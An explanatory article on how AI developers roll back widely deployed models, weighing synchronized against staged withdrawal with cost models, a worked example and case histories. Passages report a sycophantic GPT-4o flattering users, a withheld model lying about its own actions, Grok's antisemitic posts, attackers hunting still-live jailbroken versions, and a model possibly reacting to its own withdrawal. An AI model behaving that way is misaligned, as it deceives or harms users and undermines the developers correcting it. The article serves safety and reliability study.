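# Synchronized and staggered rollback of widely deployed AI models

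## What it means to roll back a deployed AI model

Rolling back an AI model means moving its users from the current version to an earlier one. Developers do it when they discover a fault after release, such as when the model has started to flatter people in distress, or when someone has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. When millions of people use the model, the developer also has to choose how quickly to roll it back. In a synchronized rollback, the developer withdraws every running copy as close to the same moment as its systems allow. In a staggered rollback, it moves users in steps, perhaps starting with a tenth of the traffic. A synchronized rollback ends exposure to the fault sooner, but it puts everybody on the replacement before anyone knows how well the replacement will work. A staggered rollback gives the developer time to find out, but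 meanwhile some people are still using a model that the developer already believes to be faulty.

### One version, many copies

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, gets most of its behavior from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The developer deploys the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), settings that control how the model selects words, and filters. Some filters are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. A model version is one fixed set of weights together with the prompt, settings and filters around it.

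A model name can refer to fixed weights or to whichever model the company currently assigns to it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, the weights behind a given model ID never change. Anthropic may still change the safety classifiers and other systems around them, so customers occasionally see small differences in behavior. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lets programmers call a model under the name "chat-latest", which the company assigned to a new model on November 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. To roll back a name like this, the AI company can reassign it to an earlier model, and every program that uses the name will switch without any work by customers, whereas a program that requests a fixed ID gets that exact model or an error.

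An instance is one running copy of a model version. A popular version runs as many instances, on machines that may differ. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The company holds all three to the same standard of output, but in August and September 2025 three bugs in the serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers, with different symptoms on different platforms. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Restoring an older set of weights would not have fixed these bugs. Before rolling back a model, the developer needs to know whether the fault lies in the version or only in some of its instances.

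Users reach the instances by several routes, and the developer does not control all of them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude in two forms. Anthropic operates one, as described in its *Claude Platform on AWS*, and Amazon operates the other, Bedrock, on its own machines and release schedule. On Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs the service, but each customer sets up and can name its own deployment of the model. Claude is also available through Google's cloud.

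For all these reasons, turning a model off everywhere at once takes minutes at best, and often hours. A partner may have to act separately. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access in every region, according to an AWS customer notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Work in progress can also delay a rollback. A Claude agent on the AWS platform that Anthropic operates can run for up to six hours without user input, and longer on Anthropic's own platform. The developer must either cut such a session off midway or let it finish on the faulty model.

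A rollback also needs machines to run the fallback model, the one that takes over the requests. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing new software safely, describes the fastest arrangement, called blue/green deployment. The operator keeps two complete copies of the system, one serving and one idle, and rolls back by switching the router to the idle copy. This takes twice the hardware, which is a lot to leave idle when the system is a large AI model. A developer that has already given the old version's machines to the new one must load the old version again before it can send users to it.

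A routine fix can take two weeks to reach every platform that serves a model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the company fixed one of the 2025 bugs on September 4 and finished distributing the fix on September 18. According to the technology site FAUN.dev, the fix reached Google's cloud on September 16, two days before it reached Bedrock. These dates show a lag between platforms, though not how quickly Anthropic could distribute a fix in an emergency.

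### Partial fix, earlier version, or withdrawal

People use "pulling a model" for at least three different things. The mildest is an interim mitigation, a quick partial fix that leaves the weights unchanged, such as a new system prompt or an extra filter. A rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. A shutdown removes access to the deployed version, whether or not another model takes its place. A developer can use these in sequence. For example, when a GPT-4o update turned out to be sycophantic (too eager to please and agree), OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began a rollback on Monday that took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

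The word "shutdown" also applies to routine retirements. OpenAI uses it for the planned date after which a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". On June 11, 2026, for instance, it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on December 11 and recommended a replacement. It also advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. An emergency shutdown ends in the same technical state, but customers don't get six months to do that testing.

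Even after an abrupt shutdown, users may still have access to other models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed up when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went down. But a customer's software does not necessarily switch to such a model automatically. Claude has a server-side fallback setting, but Microsoft's cloud does not support it, so customers there have to write the fallback into their own programs.

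A developer can carry out any of these actions in one sweep or in stages. It has several ways to divide the stages:

- By share of traffic. A load balancer, the component that distributes requests among machines, sends a small percentage to the earlier version, and the operator raises the percentage over time.
- By region. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* describes regional endpoints on the Amazon and Google clouds, which keep requests inside one geographic area, alongside global endpoints, which send them wherever there is room. Global routing makes this kind of staging leaky, since a request from a region that has already gone back could land in one that has not.
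- By platform, with the developer's own app first and partner clouds later, or the reverse.
- By customer group. OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 with eligible paid plans only, and the same division would serve for a withdrawal.
- By feature. The developer might switch off web browsing or code execution and leave plain conversation running.

### The 2023 list of deployment corrections

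*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the first systematic list of what a developer can do about a dangerous model after release. It sorts the options into five types and draws heavily on an earlier appendix of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues.

| Type of correction | Options |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular people or groups; keep or widen access for an approved list (an "allowlist") |
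| Access frequency limits | Cap the calls the model makes to other software, the prompts it accepts, its end users, or the applications that run on it |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorten the text the model can handle at once; reset sessions; limit customers' further training of the model; filter outputs; train dangerous abilities away; limit how many users one instance deals with; limit autonomous action |
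| Use-case restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions of the model; restrict its use of outside tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market; cut power to the machines; destroy the model and its data; bar its return until an independent review approves it |

A developer can combine these measures and trigger them by hand or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues see a case for automatic triggers where a failure would spread too fast for people to deliberate. They offer many partial measures because a company that has only an off switch will hesitate to use it because of the effect on customers, while a narrower restriction is easier to impose as a precaution.

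Rollback is not a separate entry in the list. It comes up under market removal, with a warning that the developer may also have to pull one or more previous versions if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. Two versions released months apart may share the same base weights, much of the same training data and the same filters, so a jailbreak that works on the newer one may well work on the older. In that case rolling back would not fix the fault, and the developer would have to choose between a patched version and a shutdown. The list covers what to restrict and for whom, but not timing, and a developer could apply almost every entry everywhere at once or in stages.

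Synchronized and staggered rollback are options only for models that a developer serves from its own or its partners' computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can take down its own download page, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but people who have the old copies can keep running them. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models, and the same holds for leaked or stolen weights. This is one reason they advise developers to be careful about which partners hold the weights.

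### Why a staged withdrawal is not a staged launch in reverse

Software companies have long released changes gradually, usually through a canary release, in which the operator gives a change to a small share of users first and watches for faults before extending it to more. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to detect gas. According to *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, some companies pick the first users at random and others begin with their own employees. Google compares the part of the service that receives the change, which it calls the canary, with the rest, which it calls the control.

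In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives all the traffic, 20% of all requests fail. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and the operator learns of the defect with a twentieth as many failures.

Now suppose that the faulty version is already serving everyone, and the operator cautiously moves the first 5% of traffic back to the old one. The other 95% stays where it was, so 19% of all requests still fail. The same small step that protected nearly everybody at launch protects nearly nobody in a withdrawal. During a staged launch, most people wait on the old version, which has a record of working, and a day's delay costs them only a day without the improvements. During a staged withdrawal they wait on the version under suspicion. (Calling off a launch is cheaper still. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to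 release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, no customer lost a model that their work relied on.)

An operator may have good reasons to withdraw a model gradually. The earlier version's record comes from earlier conditions, and since then customers may have built on features it lacks and the number of users may have grown. OpenAI said it spent a day on the GPT-4o rollback to maintain stability and avoid new problems. A staged rollback also lets the operator compare the two versions over the same period. If everyone moves at once, the operator can only compare the hours before with the hours after, and Google's engineers distrust that kind of test because usage changes with the time of day and the day of the week.

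A canary detects some faults better than others. Google recommends starting with the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests, and warns that a handful of queries reveals little about a service whose users ask for very different things. Chatbots get some of the most varied requests of any service. A faulty AI model can also do well on the usual measures. In OpenAI's small trial before the GPT-4o update, the users who tried the sycophantic model seemed to like it. A canary stage in a rollback would probably catch a fallback model that crashes or slows down, but it is much less likely to catch one that gives subtly worse advice.

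Both kinds of staging create version skew, a period in which old and new versions run side by side and may conflict. In Google's example, a client sends two requests in a row, and the canary's answer to the first changes the second, which goes to the control. A chatbot conversation is a long chain of such requests. If later turns go to a different version, that version continues from text it did not write, including anything the faulty version wrote.

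### What the choice turns on

Four considerations decide between synchronized and staggered rollback, and some favor one approach while others favor the other. The most obvious is continued harm, because users stay exposed as long as their instances of the faulty version keep running. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, so the last 5% of a staggered rollback across that whole group would have been about 25 million people. How much each hour matters depends on the fault, since an hour of excessive flattery does far less harm than an hour of usable instructions for making a pathogen.

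In a correlated failure, many instances or users fail together because they share one cause. A fault in a widely used model version is already a correlated failure, which is a reason to withdraw the version quickly. But a synchronized rollback risks another, because it moves everyone to the same fallback model within the same hour. If that model has its own flaw, or too few machines to run it, everyone is affected at once.

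Keeping a model in service matters more as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause serious economic damage or deaths. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that thousands of other products rely on.

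Attackers can exploit the time it takes to withdraw a model. Once a developer begins to withdraw a version, anyone watching can guess that something is wrong with it, and under a staggered plan they can look for a region or cloud platform where it is still available. Security engineers use the term "patch gap" for the time between when a fix becomes visible to attackers and when it reaches a given user. To deny attackers a head start, they practice coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw keeps it private until the affected parties have a fix ready, and everyone publishes at an agreed time. Exceptions for trusted customers can also leave attackers a way in to the model. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company cuts off even its approved users, because attackers could break into their accounts and continue using the model.

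## Models of the trade-off between speed and caution

System administrators face a similar choice when a software company publishes a security patch. Installing it the same day risks breaking a working system, because hardly anyone has tried the patch yet, while waiting risks a break-in through the hole it closes. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models this trade-off as a pair of cost functions, which also work for rollbacks with some changes.

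### When to install a patch

The two costs on day t after the patch comes out are:

cost of patching = p_fail(t) × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing it)

cost of not patching = p_breach(t) × (cost of recovering from a break-in)

p_fail(t) is the chance, judged on day t, that the patch is bad. A patch is good or bad from the start, but the administrator's estimate falls each day that others use the patch without trouble. The chance of a break-in, p_breach(t), rises at first as word of the vulnerability spreads and attackers write tools to exploit it. Beattie and colleagues advise patching at the earliest time when patching costs no more than not patching. If installation is nearly free, and a break-in costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch, the rule simplifies to p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t).

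To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Of these, 112 had patches, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the 112, or about 18%. Three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the 20 problems were found within 17.5 days, though one took 500. The discovery of bad patches slowed noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so they recommend installing patches at one of those two points. They had no comparable data for p_breach, which depends on who wants to attack the site. The Honeynet Project put deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet and found that some survived only a few days, so the owner of a similarly vulnerable machine cannot wait 10 days to install a patch.

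The point where the two risks cross does not always have the lowest total risk, although Beattie and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose the expected loss from a bad patch starts at 10 and falls by 1 a day, while the expected loss from a break-in starts at 0 and rises by 2 a day. The lines cross after three and a third days, when the total is 13.3, compared with 10 for patching immediately. To get the lowest total, the administrator should wait only as long as another day reduces the first loss by more than it increases the second. The same test works for a rollback, with hours in place of days.

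The simplest case is one administrator with one patch. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release patches and a firm that decides when to install them. Total losses are lowest when the firm installs patches as the vendor releases them. Without coordination, the two may settle on different schedules, but sharing the cost of patching can align them. AI developers have a milder version of this problem, because partner clouds and customers who use fixed model IDs keep their own schedules.

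Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat the arrival of a patch as a shock to both confidentiality and availability. They work out when a large organization should install the patch from how much it values each, so a hospital and a bank could both be right to install the same patch on different days.

### Waiting teaches less in a rollback

Waiting to install a patch is useful because other people try it first and report problems. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A developer rolling back its own model is in roughly that position. Nobody else will move to the fallback first, so waiting a day reveals nothing unless the developer moves some users to it or runs tests.

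Two differences between rolling back an AI model and patching a server favor speed. The fallback model usually has a track record, so its initial risk of failure is lower than a new patch's. The initial harm from waiting is also higher, because a faulty model is already talking to people, while an unpatched server may go weeks without being attacked.

Beattie and colleagues also leave out the option of switching the service off. In their view, anyone who can do without a service whenever it needs a security update probably should not be running it. For AI developers a shutdown is a real option, and a calculation about rollbacks has to quantify the harm from lost service.

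### A worked example

Suppose a faulty model handles 500 million sessions a day and causes one serious harm per 10 million sessions, or 50 a day. The developer can move all users to an earlier version at once, or at a steady rate over 24 hours. The rollback itself has a 2% chance of causing a six-hour outage, perhaps because the earlier version no longer works with some other part of the service. These are round numbers invented to show how the calculation works.

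Over the 24 hours, the share of users on the faulty version falls steadily from 100% to zero, averaging 50%, so the faulty version handles another 250 million sessions and causes 25 more serious harms. An instantaneous rollback would avoid all of these harms.

A six-hour outage affecting every user would lose a quarter of a day's sessions, or 125 million. If all users are moved at once, a 2% chance of this outage gives an expected loss of 2.5 million sessions. If the developer instead moves users in stages, and notices the trouble and stops when 5% have moved, the expected loss is a twentieth as large, or 125,000 sessions.

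Staging thus results in 25 more serious harms but prevents the loss of an average of 2,375,000 sessions, or 95,000 sessions per additional harm. If preventing one serious harm is worth more than 95,000 lost sessions, the synchronized rollback is better.

The staged rollback puts 250 million sessions through the faulty model to save about 2.4 million from an outage, a ratio of about 105 to 1. Staging is therefore worthwhile only if a lost session does, on average, more than 105 times as much damage as a session with the faulty model. That seems unlikely for most chatbot conversations, since people can come back later, but it is more plausible for software that dispatches ambulances.

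In general, the break-even number of lost sessions per harm is

2 × q × D × (1 − f) ÷ (h × T)

where q is the chance that the rollback causes an outage, D the length of the outage in days, f the share of users in the first step, h the number of serious harms per session, and T the length of the staged rollback in days. The number of sessions a day cancels out. A service with a million users and one with a billion get the same answer if the other inputs match.

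The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Further harms from staging | Expected sessions saved by staging | Break-even: lost sessions per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 2.4 million | 95,000 |
| One harm per million sessions | 250 | 2.4 million | 9,500 |
| A quick filter stops 90% of the harm | 2.5 | 2.4 million | 950,000 |
| The earlier version does half as much harm as the faulty one, instead of none | 12.5 | 2.4 million | 190,000 |
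| 10% chance of an outage | 25 | 11.9 million | 475,000 |
| 0.2% chance of an outage | 25 | 240,000 | 9,500 |
| The first step reveals only a quarter of such problems | 25 | 590,000 | 24,000 |
| 5% of users for one hour, then everyone else | 2 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |

A developer who would accept 100,000 lost sessions to prevent one harm should choose the synchronized rollback in the original example, but the staged one if a filter has already stopped most of the harm. An interim mitigation can change which rollback is better because it reduces the harm that occurs during each hour of delay.

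The last row matters most in practice. Rolling back the first 5% provides nearly all the protection against an outage, while nearly all the harm occurs in the 23 hours that follow. A short trial followed by a complete switch keeps that protection with about a twelfth of the harm. A slow, even rollback makes sense only if operators can learn something from the later steps that they could not learn from the first.

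The example's six-hour outage is about right for a serious failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) collected public reports of large overload failures, and the most common length was between 4 and 10 hours. The longest lasted more than 73 hours, which would raise the break-even to about 1.2 million. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious AI service incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours to fix, and a quarter of the May incidents took more than about 49. But 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint (a single address at which customers reach a model), so most were far smaller than the outage in the example.

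The assumption that 2% of rollbacks cause outages is harder to check. Google attributes most of its incidents to releases of new software or settings, and a rollback is also a release. This shows that releases are risky, but not what share of them go wrong. Beattie and colleagues did measure a share, and found that 18% of patches were faulty. However, they counted every patch that a vendor revised or withdrew, whether or not it caused an outage, and patches, unlike rollbacks, introduce new code. If 18% of rollbacks caused outages, the break-even would be about 850,000.

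### Attackers who choose their route

The example treats harm as diffuse, falling at random among ordinary sessions, so moving half the users to the earlier version prevents half the harm. This assumption fits reasonably well for a model that flatters people or gives bad medical advice, but not for a jailbreak that somebody wants to use. A person seeking help with a weapon will look for a version where the jailbreak still works instead of accepting the one the load balancer assigns.

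When a faulty version is withdrawn by region or cloud, attackers can sign up where it is still running. Random assignment hardly slows them down either. If 5% of requests are still randomly sent to the faulty version, an attacker who sends 59 requests has a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. A script can send that many in about a minute. Tying each account to one version makes this harder, since the attacker then needs dozens of accounts, but professional attackers often have them.

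For this kind of fault, the danger lasts until no instance of the faulty version is reachable. Suppose that each day the version remains reachable carries a 1% chance that someone uses it to do damage equal to 10,000 of the ordinary serious harms. That adds an expected 100 harms per day. In the 24-hour rollback, the expected total rises from 25 to 125, and the break-even falls from 95,000 lost sessions to 19,000.

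Suppose the developer uses the quick rollback, with 5% of users for an hour and then everyone else, but one partner cloud with 1% of the traffic takes the full 24 hours. The diffuse harm is only about 2.5, but the expected harm from attack is still 100, because the attacker needs only that one cloud. A lag between clouds, like the two days in Anthropic's 2025 repairs, matters in proportion to the slower cloud's share of users when harm is diffuse, but with a jailbreak it could matter more than everything the developer does on its own machines.

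A staged withdrawal may also increase the number of attackers, since security researchers have shown that a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. If the fault lies in the model's own aims, the model might in principle react to signs that its developer is withdrawing it.

If the danger comes from one ability, such as answering questions about pathogens or running code, the developer can block that ability everywhere at once and then move users to the earlier version in steps. Safety during the rollback then depends on how well the block works. A filter that stops 90% of random dangerous requests may stop far fewer from someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

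### Room on the fallback model

In practice, a synchronized rollback can cause an outage through load alone, but the models so far use the same fixed chance of an outage for both kinds of rollback.

Suppose the machines that run the fallback model have a capacity of 1.0 and already carry a load of 0.4 from customers who never left it. The faulty version carries a load of 0.8. If the developer moves everyone at once, the load on the fallback machines rises to 1.2, which exceeds their capacity. They have room for another 0.6, or three quarters of the load that needs to move.

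A service that receives 20% more requests than it can handle often answers far fewer than the five sixths it has capacity for. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, gives an example. A cluster of servers that was handling 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after a neighboring cluster fails. Its servers run short of memory and processing time, and some crash, so it completes well under 1,000 requests a second. The load balancer then sends the traffic elsewhere and overloads the next cluster. This may take only a couple of minutes.

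Retries make this worse because most programs resend failed requests. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The 100 that fail come back a second later on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300, and so on. If several layers of software each retry, the attempts multiply. When an AI agent sends a request through a code library and then a gateway, and each of the three tries three times, one request can become 27.

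An overload can outlast its cause. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and described it as much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service with capacity for 1,000 requests a second is handling 700 when a background task briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, users and programs retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and the retries continue, even though the service could handle its ordinary traffic without them.

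To stop a cascading failure, the operator usually has to turn away much of the traffic. Google describes a service that starts crashing at 11,000 requests a second. Reducing traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because by then most of the servers are down. If only a tenth are healthy, traffic has to drop to about 1,000 before the rest can recover. Restarting can itself cause an overload, as it did during a Google Cloud outage in June 2025.

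Huang and colleagues found 22 of these failures at 11 organizations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers' mistakes, including faulty releases and settings, triggered about 45%. The sample contains only incidents serious enough for a public report, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary release ends this way. But it does show that the six-hour outage in the worked example is a known kind of event with a known cause, and that moving a large load all at once can easily cause one.

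Moving users to a fallback model is especially difficult for AI services. They cache partly processed conversations to save work, but one model cannot use another's cache. The fallback therefore has to process long, ongoing conversations from the beginning, so the same number of requests takes more computing than usual. Spare hardware is also scarce. In the Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, a shortage of spare graphics processors limited how fast engineers could move work away from bad machines. Rerouting traffic was the effective fix in only 7 of the 156 incidents and adding capacity in 15, and engineers always had to add the capacity manually.

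A staged rollback avoids the shortage without extra hardware by reusing machines, but it takes time. As users leave the faulty version, the developer can load the earlier version onto the machines they were using. Once all the machines have changed over, the earlier version can serve everyone. If the faulty version also had a capacity of 1.0, the fallback ends up with a capacity of 2.0 for a load of 1.2.

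A synchronized rollback is still possible if the developer is willing to turn people away. It could shut down the faulty version, move the three quarters of users it has capacity for, and refuse the rest until more machines are ready. If that takes two hours, it would refuse about 10 million sessions. Allowing those sessions on the faulty version instead would cause one serious harm in expectation. When harm is diffuse, refusing them is therefore worthwhile only if one serious harm outweighs 10 million lost sessions, and few people would say it does. If the fault is a jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon, the developer may well have to refuse them anyway.

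Developers can prepare for much of this. Google recommends testing a service until it fails, rejecting excess requests early and with little computation, and making programs wait for increasingly long, random intervals between retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can combine queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is at risk. A developer that has done this work before an emergency knows how many users it can move to its fallback at once.

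### What a small first step can reveal

The quick plan in the worked example depends on the first 5% of users revealing the problem, and they are less likely to reveal a rare one.

If a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ p, so detecting a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions requires about 30,000 sessions. In the example, 5% of traffic is 25 million sessions a day, so 30,000 sessions occur in less than two minutes.

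A large service can therefore run a very short trial to check for common faults. But for a harm that occurs once in 10 million sessions, as rare as the one that prompted the rollback, the same formula gives a trial of 30 million sessions. At 5% of traffic, that trial would take about 29 hours, so a one-hour trial would very likely miss a similar fault in the earlier version. The steady 24-hour rollback would put 30 million sessions through the earlier version in about eight hours, but by then about 35% of users would have moved to it.

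A single crash may not show that the fallback is worse, because the current version may crash too. Suppose the current version crashes once in 20,000 sessions, and the developer wants to know whether the fallback crashes twice as often. For an 80% chance of a statistically clear answer, the developer needs about 470,000 sessions on each version, or roughly half an hour at 5% of traffic. Even then, the comparison is with a version the developer already considers faulty, so a fallback that does no worse could still be just as bad.

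These calculations assume that someone notices the fault when it happens. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Users were often the ones who reported wrong or garbled answers. The incidents date from 2020 to early 2024, and nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved. Ranganathan and colleagues report that monitors caught about 74% of the 2025 incidents they studied, though most of those were errors and timeouts rather than bad advice.

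The traffic app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. That figure understates the share of faulty releases that a first step catches, because some incidents have nothing to do with releases. If a first step caught only a quarter of problems, the break-even would fall to 24,000 lost sessions per harm, as the table shows, and the synchronized rollback would look better.

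Observing more sessions with the same share of users moved does not help detect overload. In the capacity example, moving 5% of users raises the load on the fallback from 0.40 to 0.44, and no problem appears until three quarters of users have moved. Google warns that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial in a quiet hour can miss them. A developer unsure of its capacity therefore has good reason to take several steps after the first, adjusting their size as it monitors the load.

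For rare harmful answers, a forecast may work better than a trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model will respond to each test question with a particular bad behavior. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions, so the researchers can forecast results for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they tested. A developer could run such tests on its fallback models in advance, without exposing any users. But it would have to know which behaviors to test for, and a safety fault that appears after release is often one that nobody thought of.

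### Costs outside the calculation

In the worked example the fault is certain, but a real developer often has to decide while still checking reports, some of which turn out to be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that 11% of incidents in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. If the chance that the fault exists is only 50%, the expected harm from waiting halves and the break-even doubles to 190,000. An hour spent investigating before the rollback could then be worth more than an hour spent staging it.

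Averages also hide how severe a failure would be. A rollback either goes smoothly or causes 125 million sessions to fail, so the expected loss of 2.5 million sessions never occurs. A company that made hundreds of rollbacks could reasonably go by the average, but few developers will withdraw a major model that often. The same caution applies to the 1% chance of a catastrophic attack, which is a guess multiplied by another guess. If the true chance were 0.01%, it would hardly affect the result, and if it were 10%, it would determine the result.

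Caution also harms different people from the ones it protects. In the staged rollback, 25 people or their victims come to serious harm so that millions of others can keep working without interruption. The formula can weigh one against the other only after someone has decided how much interruption is as bad as one case of serious harm. The company that decides this loses revenue and customers in an outage, while much of the harm falls on other people.

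## Rollbacks that AI developers chose to make

Since the start of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have published dates for about a dozen faults in their AI products that they reversed voluntarily. Most of these faults made a model less useful, and few were dangerous. But the dates show how long developers take to notice a fault in a live model, and how long they then take to undo it.

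### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented rollback is that of the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI gives most of the dates, and the last one comes from MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI starts to roll out the update.
- Friday, April 25: The rollout finishes.
- Saturday and Sunday: Staff monitor usage and feedback, and by Sunday they are sure that the model is misbehaving.
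- Late Sunday night: OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI begins a full rollback to the previous version.
- Tuesday, April 29: Chief executive Sam Altman announces that free users are back on the previous version and that paid subscribers will follow.

During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

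OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Offline tests of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Users in an A/B test, a small trial that compares two versions, seemed to like the update. The only warning came when some expert testers tried the model by hand and felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

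The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained that version to earn better ratings. A small trial of a fallback model would have the same weakness if the developer judged the model by a measure that it had also used in training.

OpenAI never said what it thought might break if the rollback took less than 24 hours. The slow pace probably added little to the total harm. If the rollback proceeded at a steady rate, it added the equivalent of half a day of full exposure to the nearly three days before it. The new system prompt had also already reduced the harm, though OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much.

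The previous version of GPT-4o may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while", and OpenAI was still testing new fixes after the rollback.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block launches over behavioral problems, even when A/B tests looked good. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped that model before deployment for such problems, including the model's dishonesty about its own actions. All of these changes concern launches, and OpenAI announced no change to how it would carry out the next rollback.

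On June 6, 2025, OpenAI said it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, after its automated monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The one-sentence notice in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* does not describe how the company staged the rollback.

### A quick prompt change before a slower rollback

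OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt as an interim mitigation, then rolled the model back. The prompt change was faster because it did not require loading different weights onto any machine.

But a prompt change can introduce a new fault. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that told the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that staff later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. OpenAI had far less time to test its emergency prompt for GPT-4o, so a developer in that position should monitor the new prompt as closely as the rollback.

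If the fault is in the prompt, correcting the prompt may be enough. xAI lets anyone read the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, so users of the social network X were able to notice in February 2025 that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, told users the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

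### Grok, Tay and Galactica

A more serious fault began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, when xAI changed code behind Grok's account on X and accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the instructions was not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, and the prompt led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok publicly praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes.

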